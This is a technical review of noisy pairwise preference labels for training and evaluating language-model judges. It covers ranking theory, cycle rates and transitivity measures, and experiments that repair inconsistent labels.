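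Negahban and colleagues also measure how well a graph is connected, using the spectral gap of a random walk that moves from each item to a random one of its opponents. The gap is larger when the walk's position stops depending on its starting point sooner. In their theorem, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels. They recommend choosing pairs that make the gap large, when the pairs can be chosen.

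Plain Bradley-Terry estimation has a stricter requirement, strong connection, which means that a path of wins leads from every item to every other. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that this condition is necessary and sufficient, according to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022). *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that nobody can check the condition until the labels have been collected.

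*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* derives how much repetition is enough. Suppose the comparisons connect all n items, each compared pair has at least L labels, and no item is more than κ times as strong as another. Then the condition holds with probability at least

1 − n(n − 1) [κ/(1 + κ)]^L.

For four responses and κ = 9, 95% assurance takes 53 labels per pair. Preference datasets often have only one.

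### What the main guarantees cover

Shah and Wainwright analyze a very simple method, which ranks items by the number of comparisons they win. Every pair is equally likely to receive labels and gets m of them on average. Let Δ be the smallest gap between two neighboring items in their probability of beating a random item. If

Δ ≥ 8 √[log n / (n m)],

then counting wins returns the entire true ranking with an error probability of at most 1/n^13. They also prove a limit that applies to every method. If the gap between the top k items and the rest may be as small as √[log n / (n m)] / 7, then for some sets of win probabilities any method picks the wrong top k at least one time in seven. The constants 8 and 1/7 differ by a factor of 56. Because the required gap shrinks with the square root of m, that leaves a factor of about 3,100 in the number of labels.

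The random choice of pairs is essential here. In the earlier six-response example, the win-loss rate reversed a correct label because P had been compared with the two strongest responses and Q with the two weakest. Under random pairing, no response has systematically harder opponents, and chance differences in difficulty shrink as labelers compare more pairs. Collecting more labels on the same pairs does not reduce these differences. Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items with Bradley-Terry noise and increased the number of labels per pair while holding the average number of opponents fixed. The error of ranking by share of wins stayed above zero however many labels they added, while the error of Rank Centrality kept falling.

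The guarantee for Rank Centrality assumes Bradley-Terry noise and randomly chosen pairs. If the total number of labels grows faster than n log n, the relative error of the estimated strengths approaches zero as n grows. Under the flip model, Shah and Wainwright's condition requires far more labels, on the order of n³ log n / γ², where γ = 1/2 − p. Their result requires counting wins to put every pair in the right order, whereas two items with nearly equal strengths can swap places without adding much to Rank Centrality's error.

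For the flip model with one label per pair, Braverman and Mossel prove that the Kemeny ranking, the order that contradicts the fewest labels, is close to the true order. With high probability, the largest distance between an item's position and its true position grows only as log n, and the average distance stays below a constant. The exact order cannot be recovered reliably, because two neighbors in the true order have the same relation to every other item. Only their own label shows which comes first, and it is wrong with probability p.

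This sets a limit on every repair method. With nine responses, 10% flips and no prior reason to favor any order, at least 0.8 of the eight neighboring pairs will be wrong on average after repair. The chance of a fully correct ranking is at most 0.9^4, or about 66%, because nine responses contain four neighboring pairs with no responses in common. The original 36 labels contain 3.6 errors on average, and aggregation can reduce only the 2.8 that involve responses at least two places apart.

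Repair therefore works best on pairs that differ clearly and does little for close pairs. Under Bradley-Terry noise, comparisons with other responses help slightly with close pairs, because the better response wins those comparisons a little more often. But this indirect evidence is weak, and Bradley-Terry errors are most common on close pairs.

Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, extend the analysis to sparse labels. With N labels on randomly chosen pairs, the best possible method leaves, in the worst case, a number of misordered pairs proportional to n³/(Nγ²), until that number becomes comparable to the total number of pairs. Halving the number of labels therefore doubles the number of misordered pairs. Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% halves γ, so the same accuracy takes four times as many labels.

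Choosing each new pair based on earlier answers requires far fewer labels. Braverman and Mossel give a method of this kind that needs on the order of n log n labels, and *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no method can reliably recover the exact order with a number of labels that grows more slowly than this, even if it can repeat questions. Only someone collecting new labels can use this approach, since the pairs in an existing dataset are fixed.

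### From large samples to a handful of responses

These theorems describe rankings of many items, but a prompt typically has between two and nine responses. For four responses with 10% flips, Shah and Wainwright's condition holds only from about 555 labels per pair, where it guarantees an error probability below one in 67 million. That is far more certainty than is needed in practice. But with five labels per pair, the majority votes on all six pairs are already correct about 95% of the time.

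The other guarantees are even less informative at this size. The version of Negahban and colleagues' theorem for a fixed set of pairs requires more than 150 million labels per pair for 95% assurance when four responses are fully compared and the best is nine times as strong as the worst. The constants in Braverman and Mossel's proof limit the average displacement at 10% flips to about 51 positions, but a response in a ranking of nine can be displaced by at most eight.

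These results do not show that aggregation fails on small sets, because the proofs focus on how the requirements grow and their constants are loose. For a few responses, calculating the probabilities directly is better.

### How much error cycles reveal

Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each of the three labels flips with probability p. Two of the eight possible combinations are cycles:

- A over B, B over C, C over A contains two correct labels and one wrong one, so its probability is (1 − p)²p.
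- B over A, C over B, A over C contains one correct label and two wrong ones, so its probability is (1 − p)p².

The probability of a cycle is p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, 9% of triples contain a cycle, while 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% contain at least one error. The difference, 18.1% of triples, contains an error but no cycle, so about two thirds of the faulty triples look consistent.

| Flip probability | Triples with a cycle | Triples with an error | Faulty triples without a cycle | Wrong labels after dropping cyclic triples |
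|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 14.3% | 67% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 27.1% | 67% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 48.8% | 67% | 16.2% |
| 30% | 21.0% | 65.7% | 68% | 26.5% |

The share of faulty triples without a cycle stays near two thirds because most contain a single error, which creates no cycle if it falls on either of the two pairs that are adjacent in the true ranking. Among n responses, adjacent pairs make up 2/n of all pairs, which is half for four responses and a quarter for eight. Larger sets therefore expose a larger share of their errors.

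The cycle rate is also a poor measure of label noise when the noise is high. It rises from 21% when 30% of labels are flipped to only 25% when 50% are flipped, at which point the labels are random.

A cycle on its own does not show which label is wrong. The three labels in A over B, B over C, C over A are symmetric, so without other evidence each has the same probability of being wrong, (1 + p)/3, or about 37% when the flip rate p is 10%. Dropping all three labels therefore discards more correct labels than wrong ones on average, and reversing one at random is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

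Under Bradley-Terry noise, more of the faulty triples look consistent. When the three responses have strengths 9, 3 and 1, an error occurs in 49.4% of triples but a cycle in only 11.3%, so 77% of the faulty triples look consistent. The two directions of the cycle are equally likely under this model, whatever the strengths, so observing a cycle gives no information about the order of the three responses.

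With four responses, the other labels help locate some of the errors. Suppose annotators label all six pairs once, each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, and repair derives pairs from the win-loss rates. Averaged over the 64 possible sets of labels, weighted by their probability, repair keeps or infers 5.3 of the six pairs, and 6.2% of those are wrong, compared with 10% of the original labels. With three responses, it keeps or infers 2.7 of the three pairs, and 7.4% of those are wrong. This modest improvement depends on errors being independent, and repair loses about a tenth of the pairs.

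### Combining several independent judges

Collecting several preference graphs on the same responses allows stronger guarantees. Hu and colleagues prove such a guarantee for Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED), their method of adding up several judges' graphs and then removing cycles. They assume that the true graph has no cycles and may leave some pairs unranked, and they treat each judge's graph as an independent random distortion of it. In each judge's graph, a true arrow flips with probability δ₁, and an unranked pair receives an arrow in a random direction with probability δ₂.

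Let N be the number of graphs, |A| the number of true arrows, U the number of unranked pairs, and ε = 1/2 − δ₁. The probability that all the true arrows survive in the cleaned graph is at least

1 − 2|A| exp(−Nε²/2) − 2U exp[−Nε²/(6U²δ₂ + 2Uε)].

The theorem requires δ₁ to be below 1/2 and does not restrict δ₂. It does not rule out extra arrows between responses that the true graph leaves unranked.

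For five responses with a complete true order, |A| is 10 and U is 0, so the last term disappears. For 95% assurance, 20 exp(−Nε²/2) must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least 2 ln(400)/ε². This requires about 300 graphs at a 30% flip rate and 75 at a 10% flip rate. Hu and colleagues' experiments on choosing responses use ten candidates per question, which raises these minimums to about 375 and 94.

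Those experiments combine three judges, and at N = 3 the theorem's lower bound on the probability is negative, so it guarantees nothing about them. But the theorem's condition is sufficient, not necessary. For five responses, a direct calculation shows that majority voting has at least a 95% chance of getting all ten pairs right with 39 graphs at a 30% flip rate, or with seven at 10%. Three independent judges who each flip 10% of their labels get all ten pairs right by majority vote about 75% of the time, compared with 35% for a single judge.

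The independence assumption is harder to defend than the small number of judges. Language models learn from overlapping data, and all the judges read the same responses, so a misleading response may mislead all of them. If three judges always make the same mistakes, their combined graph is no better than one judge's. A smaller mismatch is that the theorem concerns the largest possible subgraph without cycles, while the algorithm uses a greedy method that does not always find it.

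### Using cycle counts to find wrong labels

One judge's graph can still contain clues about which labels are wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that wrong labels belong to more cycles than correct ones, and they use this to justify Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), their method of rewarding a policy according to a cleaned graph. Suppose the true order of nine responses runs from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and a wrong label places 9 above 1. Each of the seven responses between them completes a three-way cycle with that label if it is correctly labeled as worse than 1 and better than 9. If each label is flipped independently with probability p, both of those labels are correct with probability (1 − p)². At p = 10%, the wrong label therefore belongs to 7 × 0.81 = 5.67 three-way cycles on average.

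The correct label, 1 over 9, forms a cycle with response 5 only if both of the other labels are wrong, which happens with probability p². That gives an average of 0.07 cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a looser upper bound on the average for correct labels, (n − 2)p(1 − p), and conclude that wrong labels that span most of the ranking belong to at least about (1 − p)/p times as many cycles as correct labels do. When 10% of labels are flipped, that ratio is nine.

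They add that the inequality holds at any distance, but this is not true of neighbors. Count all the three-way cycles for two responses d places apart. Responses outside the span contribute equally whether the label is right or wrong, so the average difference comes entirely from those inside it:

(d − 1)[(1 − p)² − p²] = (d − 1)(1 − 2p).

For neighbors in the ranking, d is 1 and the difference is zero. In the example with nine responses, a label between neighbors belongs to 0.63 cycles on average, whether it is right or wrong. Cycle counts therefore have the same limit that Braverman and Mossel describe, and they are most useful for finding wrong labels between responses that are far apart in the ranking.

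The argument assumes that a true order exists, that every label has the same error rate below 1/2, that errors are independent, and that cycles come mainly from errors rather than from truly circular preferences. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real judges depart from these assumptions. For example, judges make more errors on difficult questions, and one response may be more accurate while another is more creative.

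They also tested the idea in simulations that satisfy these assumptions, using their greedy method, which does not count cycles. The simulations covered 25 settings, with 8 to 12 responses, error rates of 10% to 30%, and 1,000 trials per setting. Of the labels the method removed, 85.2% were wrong, compared with about 20% of all labels. The figure rose from 76.3% for 8 responses to 91.6% for 12, which fits the declining share of neighboring pairs. Elsewhere, the same appendix gives a range of 50–70% and does not explain the difference.

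These percentages describe the removed labels, so they do not show how many errors remain. With eight responses, a quarter of random errors are between responses next to each other in the ranking, and no method can reliably distinguish those errors from correct labels. The smallest simulated set also has twice as many responses as the sets of four that Liu, Zhang and colleagues use to measure how often judges produce cycles.

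### Why a shared bias survives

Combining judges averages out biases that differ between them, but not a preference for length that they all share. Hu and colleagues write more broadly that combining judges averages out both noise and biases.

Suppose response i has quality q_i and length ℓ_i, and labelers give each unit of length a bonus b. Under Bradley-Terry, the score difference that determines their choice between i and j is

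(q_i + bℓ_i) − (q_j + bℓ_j).

If labelers favor longer responses, their choices can still follow an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in which each response has the score q + bℓ, where q is its quality, ℓ is its length and b is the bonus per unit of length. Suppose A, B and C have qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words, and a bonus of 0.8 per 100 words. Their scores are then 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4, so the order reverses to C, B, A. Labelers would prefer A to C 73% of the time without the length bonus, but with it they prefer C to A 65% of the time. As labels accumulate, Bradley-Terry estimation and Rank Centrality converge on the reversed order, and so does the win-loss rate if labelers compare every pair equally often.

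*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows how to split a set of comparisons, each with a margin of preference, into one part that follows from a global ranking and other parts that run in loops. A bias that acts as a bonus attached to each response belongs entirely to the first part, because the differences in the bonus add up to zero around any loop. Removing cycles therefore leaves the bias intact, and may even make the labels follow it more closely by removing random errors that happened to go against it.

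Liu, Zhang and colleagues also separate random errors from systematic ones, such as always preferring longer answers. They define their signal probability as the chance that a label reflects a judge's systematic preference, which may itself be biased. TCR can recover the order that the judge would give without random error, but that order is correct only if the judge is unbiased.

Some biases depend on how a pair is presented. If the program shuffles the positions, a judge who favors whichever response comes first will make errors that look random, and some of those errors will appear as cycles. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the answers largely cancels this bias. It does not cancel a bias toward longer responses, because a response is equally long in either position.

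Recording the length of each response is not enough to separate a length bonus from quality within a single prompt. If every response has its own unknown quality, any length bonus can be counted as part of that quality, and both explanations fit the labels equally well. Separating them requires outside information, such as careful expert labels on a sample of pairs, or an assumption about how quality and length are related across many prompts.

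## How often preference labels disagree and form cycles

Researchers can count the cycles in a set of preference labels without knowing the true order of the responses. Published rates range from under 2% to more than 80%, but the studies count different things, so a higher rate does not always mean less consistent labels.

### Measures of consistency

The transitivity score of Liu and colleagues, s_tran(K), is the share of K-item subsets that contain no cycle:

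s_tran(K) = (1/M) Σ 1[subset i has no cycle].

The sum runs over M randomly drawn subsets, with at most 1,000 drawn for each prompt. This keeps the sampling error of one prompt's score within about three percentage points. The scores are then averaged over prompts.

A judge that tosses a coin for every pair still avoids some cycles. K items have K! orders and K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so its expected score is

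K! / 2^(K(K−1)/2).

If each label is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, a set of three items has a 75% chance of containing no cycle. The chance falls to 37.5% for four items, 11.7% for five and about one in ten million for ten. Finding no cycle in 75% of sets is therefore no better than chance for triples but far better than chance for sets of five. The share of sets without a cycle also falls with set size when most labels are right. If a true order exists and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 91% of triples contain no cycle, but only 55% of sets of five do.

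To measure commutativity, Liu and colleagues show the judge every pair in both orders. Let n be the number of items and F(i, j) the item the judge picks as better when i comes first. Then

s_comm = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i<j} 1[F(i, j) = F(j, i)].

For negation invariance they also ask which item is worse. If W(i, j) is the judge's answer to that question, then

s_neg = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} 1[W(i, j) ≠ F(i, j)].

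A judge that picks at random scores 50% on both measures. A judge that always picks the first item scores 0% on both, but it can score 100% on transitivity because the published algorithm builds the preference graph from only one presentation order for each pair.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues count whole sets of responses instead of subsets. Their Cycle Incidence Rate (CIR) is

CIR = (sets with at least one cycle / all sets) × 100%.

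Each prompt has four responses, and a tie adds no arrow to the graph. Without ties, the CIR would equal 100% minus s_tran(4), so labels chosen by coin toss would give a CIR of 62.5%. If 8% of pairs are ties, which is the average in the data, and coin tosses decide the rest, the CIR is about 53%.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, count single responses. They show the judge each pair in both orders and draw a one-way arrow only if the two verdicts agree. If the verdicts differ, they treat the pair as a tie and draw arrows in both directions. They then look for components, groups of responses in which a path of arrows leads from each response to every other. A component is non-transitive if it has at least three responses and at least one of its pairs is not a tie. Their measure is

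ρ = (responses in non-transitive components) / (all responses).

Two-way arrows have a large effect on this measure. Suppose a judge prefers A to B in both orders but changes its verdict on A and C, and on B and C, when the responses swap places. A path then leads from A to B to C and back to A, so all three responses count as non-transitive and ρ is 100%. The CIR for the same verdicts is 0%, because the two ties add no arrows. These verdicts need not contradict each other, since C may lie between A and B in quality, too close to either for the judge to tell them apart. Yu and colleagues name such small differences as one source of non-transitive preferences.

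A judge that always picks the first response turns every pair into a tie and gets a ρ of 0%, the best possible value. A judge that decides each pair by coin toss gets a ρ of more than 99.9% with seven responses.

### Disagreement between human annotators

Liu and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 80% for preference and evaluation datasets. Yu and colleagues cite a rate of 65.7% for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. For its human labels, four people compared two responses to each of about 650 questions. Two annotators guessing at random would agree half the time, so 65.7% is closer to chance than to full agreement.

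These rates also limit how well a judge can match human labels. On the AlpacaEval labels, Yu and colleagues measured 68.9% agreement between Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, and humans, which is about as high as the agreement among people.

The AlpacaEval labels cannot contain cycles because each question has only two responses, but the flip model converts disagreement into an expected cycle rate. If each label is wrong with probability p, two annotators disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs. The cycle rate for three responses is half of that, p(1 − p). At 60% agreement, the flip rate is 28% and the expected cycle rate is 20% of fully labeled triples. At 80% agreement, these rates fall to 11% and 10%. At 65.7% agreement, they are 22% and 17%.

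Halving the disagreement rate to estimate the cycle rate probably gives too many cycles, because people disagree most about close pairs. For example, under the Bradley-Terry model, if three responses have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, two annotators disagree on 31% of pairs on average. Halving that gives a cycle rate of 15.5%, but only 11.3% of triples form a cycle. The conversion also fails if annotators have different but stable preferences, since each person's labels may then contain no cycles.

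### Cycles in human labels

Liu and colleagues directly counted cycles in Summarize from Feedback, the human comparisons of summaries on which they trained their judges. Only 1.6% of the sampled sets of five contain a cycle, which gives the labels an s_tran(5) score of 98.4%.

Much of this score may come from missing labels. A cycle can form only where the compared pairs close a loop, and the data has an average of 6.29 comparisons per instance, while even five summaries have ten pairs. If six of those ten pairs are chosen at random and labeled by coin toss, the score is 59%, compared with 11.7% when all ten are labeled that way. If six coin-toss labels are spread at random over eight summaries, a set of five contains only about two of them on average, and the score is 98.4%, the same as for the real labels.

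A second result shows that the real labels are better than random ones. When Liu and colleagues reversed 10% of the training labels at random, the score fell from 98.4% to 87.6%. If the labels had already been random, they would have been just as random after the reversals, and the score would not have changed. The comparisons must therefore form enough loops to expose errors, and the original labels avoided most of the cycles they could have formed.

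The same test suggests that independent errors are rarer in these labels than annotator disagreement implies. Flipping 10% of the labels raised the share of sets with a cycle from 1.6% to 12.4%, and even 80% agreement between annotators would mean a flip rate of 11% if independent errors caused all the disagreement. Perhaps most disagreements are over close pairs, where errors seldom create cycles, or between people whose preferences differ but are each consistent.

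### Ten judges from 2023 and 2024

Liu and colleagues tested ten models as judges on three tasks. In SummEval, the judge compares the coherence of 16 summaries for each of 100 source texts. In NovelEval, it compares the relevance of 20 passages to each of 21 questions. In CaTeRS, it decides which of two events in a short story happens later, for 70 stories with at least seven events each. The following table shows the SummEval results. The judges answered directly in every column except the last, where they reasoned in writing first (chain-of-thought).

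| Judge | Human agreement | s_comm | s_neg | s_tran(5) | s_tran(5) with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 88.3 | 42.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 58.3 | 59.3 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8 | 76.1 | 48.9 | 91.0 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 95.1 | 64.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 61.3 | 52.8 | 74.1 | 87.8 | 46.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.6 | 66.9 | 75.1 | 92.8 | 67.9 |
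| Phi-3-medium | 68.8 | 71.0 | 78.1 | 96.2 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.8 | 78.1 | 78.2 | 94.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 82.5 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 79.4 |

Weak judges can be highly transitive. Llama-2-7B matches the human label only 57.5% of the time, yet 88.3% of its sets of five contain no cycle. Position bias may explain part of this. Llama-2-7B's choice changes on 42.5% of pairs when the summaries are swapped, and a judge that favors the first summary produces answers that partly follow the order of the list, which has no cycles. Mistral-7B has the second-highest transitivity score, but its commutativity score is 59.9%, and it picks the same summary as both better and worse on almost half of all questions.

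Negation scores vary widely between tasks. Llama-3-8B scores 48.9% on SummEval and 79.1% on NovelEval, while Phi-3-mini scores 75.1% on SummEval and 39.4% on NovelEval. A score below 50% means the judge gives the same answer to opposite questions more often than it would by chance.

The strongest judges disagree with people far more often than one would expect from how rarely their labels form cycles. Gemma-2-9B disagrees with the human label on 26.2% of pairs. If all these disagreements were independent errors by the judge, only about 23% of its sets of five would be free of cycles, but the measured share is 94.8%. Most of the disagreement must therefore have another source, such as errors in the human labels, mistakes on close pairs, or a stable preference that differs from the annotators'. Removing cycles from this judge's labels would leave most of the disagreement.

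#### Transitivity and self-agreement

Liu and colleagues also tested how stable the verdicts are. They sampled ten chain-of-thought answers to each comparison at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the output vary, and recorded the share that matched the majority answer. This self-agreement correlated strongly with transitivity on all three tasks.

The flip model gives a reason to expect this correlation between transitivity and stability. Suppose a judge's majority verdicts form a consistent order, and any single answer departs from the majority with probability p. At p = 5%, about 74% of sets of five contain no cycle, and at p = 10%, 55% do. Unstable answers thus produce cycles even if the judge's view is consistent on average. The correlation supports using transitivity as a quick check on stability, but not as a measure of accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every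 time.

#### Commutativity and human agreement

For each task, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write ten paraphrases of the comparison prompt. Judges generally agreed with humans more often on paraphrases that gave them higher commutativity scores. The link was stronger for Llama-3-8B than for Gemma-2-9B, and Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's training made it less sensitive to prompt wording.

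Part of this link is arithmetic. If a judge changes its verdict when the responses swap places, it matches the human label in exactly one of the two orders, which is 50% accuracy on that pair. Let c be the commutativity score and a the judge's accuracy on the pairs where its verdict does not change. Averaged over both orders, human agreement is

H = ca + (1 − c)/2.

A judge's agreement with humans (H) rises with its commutativity score (c) whenever more than half of its stable verdicts are right (a > 50%), but H cannot exceed (1 + c)/2. Llama-2-7B, with a commutativity score of 57.5%, could reach at most 78.8% agreement even if all its stable verdicts were right. Transitivity does not limit human agreement in this way.

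#### The effect of chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought lowered the transitivity score s_tran(5) in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and left it unchanged in the other. Some drops were large, such as Llama-2-7B's fall from 88.4% to 40.5% on CaTeRS. Stronger judges lost less. DeepSeek-V2, for example, fell only from 95.1% to 94.2% on NovelEval. Commutativity rose in 17 combinations and fell in 13.

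Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning leads the judge to apply different standards to different pairs. For example, it might stress accuracy in one comparison and style in the next. Another possible explanation is that reasoning weakens a position bias that had kept the direct answers in list order. The NovelEval results fit this explanation, since nine of the ten judges became more commutative and none became more transitive. But most judges became less commutative on the other two tasks, so weaker position bias cannot be the whole explanation.

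These ten judges are old and mostly small, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Current models may respond differently to chain-of-thought.

Liu and colleagues found that judges were generally more consistent on CaTeRS, which they attribute to questions about time and cause being more objective. NovelEval has only 21 questions, so small differences between models on that task are uncertain.

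### Cycles in the labels of newer judges

Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured the CIR of five judges from 2025 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one accepted and three rejected responses per prompt. They report 5.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and up to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, although another passage of the paper gives a maximum of 6.7%. Three of the six pairs in each set compare two rejected responses, which the benchmark does not rank, so a judge that always picks the accepted response can still produce a cycle among the rejected ones.

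The wording of the prompt changes the rate by as much as the choice of judge. The following results are for one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, under four prompts:

| Prompt | CIR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P4 | 2.3% | 76.8% |
| P3 | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| P5 | 6.3% | 84.2% |
| P2 | 6.7% | 85.7% |

The more accurate prompts produced more cycles, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute to ties. Prompt P2, for example, tells the judge to prefer clear winners and to reserve ties for responses of equal quality. A prompt like this produces more arrows, both right and wrong, while a prompt that leads to more ties leaves fewer arrows to form a cycle. A judge may therefore have a low CIR because it declares many ties rather than because it is reliable.

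Ties may also affect the accuracy column. The written procedure counts a tie as a wrong answer, but a figure caption says tied outputs are excluded from accuracy. If ties count as wrong, a prompt that produces more of them lowers both accuracy and CIR, which could explain the correlation between the two.

Hu and colleagues report much higher figures. They generated ten responses to each problem with Llama3-70B and had five judges compare them. Even with GPT-4o as the judge, 64% of the preference graphs contained a cycle on HumanEval (programming problems) and 38% did on MATH (mathematics problems). A graph counts if it contains even one cycle, and ten responses make 45 pairs and 120 triples. Many responses were probably also close in quality, since all ten came from the same model.

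The highest figures come from Yu and colleagues, who had several judges compare seven models' responses to AlpacaEval questions. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, an average of 67.96% of the responses across five test sets were in non-transitive components, ranging from 63.7% to 75.4%. When the prompt allowed ties, the range rose to 72–80%. They also computed a structural entropy, which is 0 if the verdicts form a strict order and rises as they depart from one. It averaged 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Max.

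Smaller models did not always do worse by this measure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 81.5%, but Auto-J-13B, a judge built on Llama-2, averaged 56.6%, well below Qwen2.5-Max. Auto-J may be more consistent, or it may reverse so many verdicts when the responses swap places that whole groups consist only of ties, which the measure leaves out. Yu and colleagues found that frequent ties lowered the measured non-transitivity in this way on one of their test sets.

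### Why the published rates are not comparable

A single wrong label gives very different results under these measures. In the following example, seven responses have the true order 1 to 7, and the judge labels 20 of the 21 pairs correctly. The error puts either response 3 or response 7 above response 1.

| Measure | Wrong label: 3 over 1 | Wrong label: 7 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 4.8% | 4.8% |
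| Triples with a cycle | 2.9% | 14.3% |
| Sets of five with a cycle | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Whole sets with a cycle, as in the CIR | 100% | 100% |
| Responses in non-transitive components (ρ) | 42.9% | 100% |

Counting whole sets treats both errors alike, because either one creates a cycle. Under ρ, the error of preferring 7 to 1 affects every response, because it completes a cycle from 1 through all the others to 7 and back to 1. ρ can therefore be near 70% even when the judge got few of its comparisons wrong.

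For studies that do not use two-way arrows, the last column of the next table roughly corrects for the number of responses. It gives the flip rate that would produce the reported share of cycles, assuming a true order, no ties and independent errors.

| Study and judge | Responses | Effect of a tie | Unit counted | Share with a cycle | Equivalent flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ten models on SummEval, direct answers | 5 per subset | No ties allowed | Subset | 3.8–17.5% | 0.6–3.2% |
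| Liu, Zhang and colleagues, five models | 4 | No arrow | Whole set | 5.0–8.2% | 1.7–2.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o on MATH | 10 | No arrow | Whole set | 38% | 1.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o on HumanEval | 10 | No arrow | Whole set | 64% | 2.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Max | 7 | Two-way arrow | Single response | 68% (ρ) | None |

The figures of 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 64% for GPT-4o on HumanEval correspond to almost the same flip rate per label. Most of the gap comes from using ten responses instead of four.

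The equivalent flip rates do not measure how often these judges make mistakes. Judges err most on close pairs, where a wrong label seldom creates a cycle, so the real rate of random errors could be several times higher. Ties hide further errors, and stable biases cause no cycles. The studies also differ in their tasks and in how the judges answer. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the judge writes an explanation before each verdict, while under prompt P2 of Liu, Zhang and colleagues it gives only a verdict. A fair comparison of two judges would need the same responses, prompt and treatment of ties, with the tie rate reported next to the cycle rate.

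## Training on repaired human labels: the REPAIR experiments

To test repair, Liu and colleagues deliberately damaged a set of human labels, repaired it, and trained the same model on each version. They presented the work in July 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference. In the abstract, they claim that REPAIR makes models more consistent "while maintaining alignment with human preferences". The detailed results come from a preprint of the same work, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Measuring, Evaluating and Improving Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*.

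### How the experiment worked

The labels come from Summarize from Feedback, whose 64,832 comparisons cover summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. Liu and colleagues used the comparisons of overall quality and left out the ratings on separate criteria. They say they trained on the entire training set, but report only about 14,800 comparisons and don't explain the gap. At 6.29 comparisons per instance (a source text with its summaries), 14,800 comparisons would cover about 2,350 instances.

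These labels contained few cycles, so the team simulated noise by flipping a random 10% of them (about 1,480). REPAIR then ranked the summaries of each text by win-loss rate and derived a new set of pairs from each ranking. A larger version of the repaired set also includes negated questions, which ask for the worse summary.

| Training set | Comparisons | Per instance | Sets of five without a cycle | Training updates |
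|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 14,800 | 6.29 | 98.4% | Not used for training |
| 10% of labels flipped | 14,800 | 6.29 | 87.6% | 3,700 |
| Repaired | 30,900 | 13.2 | 100% | 7,725 |
| Repaired, with negated questions | 61,800 | 26.4 | 100% | 15,450 |

Training made two passes over the data with eight comparisons per update, so the model trained on the repaired set received about twice as many updates as the one trained on the flipped labels.

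The team trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a judge on each of the last three sets. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W + (α/r) BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. With r = 16, the setting in this experiment, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The scaling factor α was 64. Each model trained on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor.

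### Results on human labels

The team tested every model on the same 200 randomly chosen instances that were not in the training data. The last three columns of the table give the scores for transitivity, commutativity and negation invariance.

| Training set | Human agreement | s_tran(5) | s_comm | s_neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
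| Repaired | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired, with negated questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the unrepaired human labels, even though a tenth of them were flipped. This training raised transitivity by 10.8 points and human agreement by 6.0. Repairing the labels added another 3.5 points of transitivity and 2.8 of commutativity, while human agreement fell by 0.2.

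Repair made the verdicts more transitive, reducing the share of sets of five with a cycle from 8.1% to 4.6%, a cut of more than two fifths. But if independent random errors caused all the cycles, those shares would correspond to error rates of about 1.4% and 0.8% per verdict, so repair would have removed fewer than one error per hundred verdicts.

Repair alone did not improve negation invariance. On about 39% of questions, each trained judge still picked the same summary as both the better one and the worse one. Adding negated questions raised the negation invariance score to 87.9%, while the other three scores fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra questions distracted the model or made it forget some of its training, but drops this small could easily be chance. A user who only needs consistent answers could avoid the problem without training by always asking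 which summary is better and reversing the answer to find the worse one.

### How many repaired pairs are new

The repaired set contains 16,100 more comparisons than the original, but many of the extra comparisons may be the same pairs in the other order. Liu and colleagues give the repaired data a commutativity score of 100% and leave the original data's score blank. Computing this score requires pairs in both orders, so the repaired set probably contains them.

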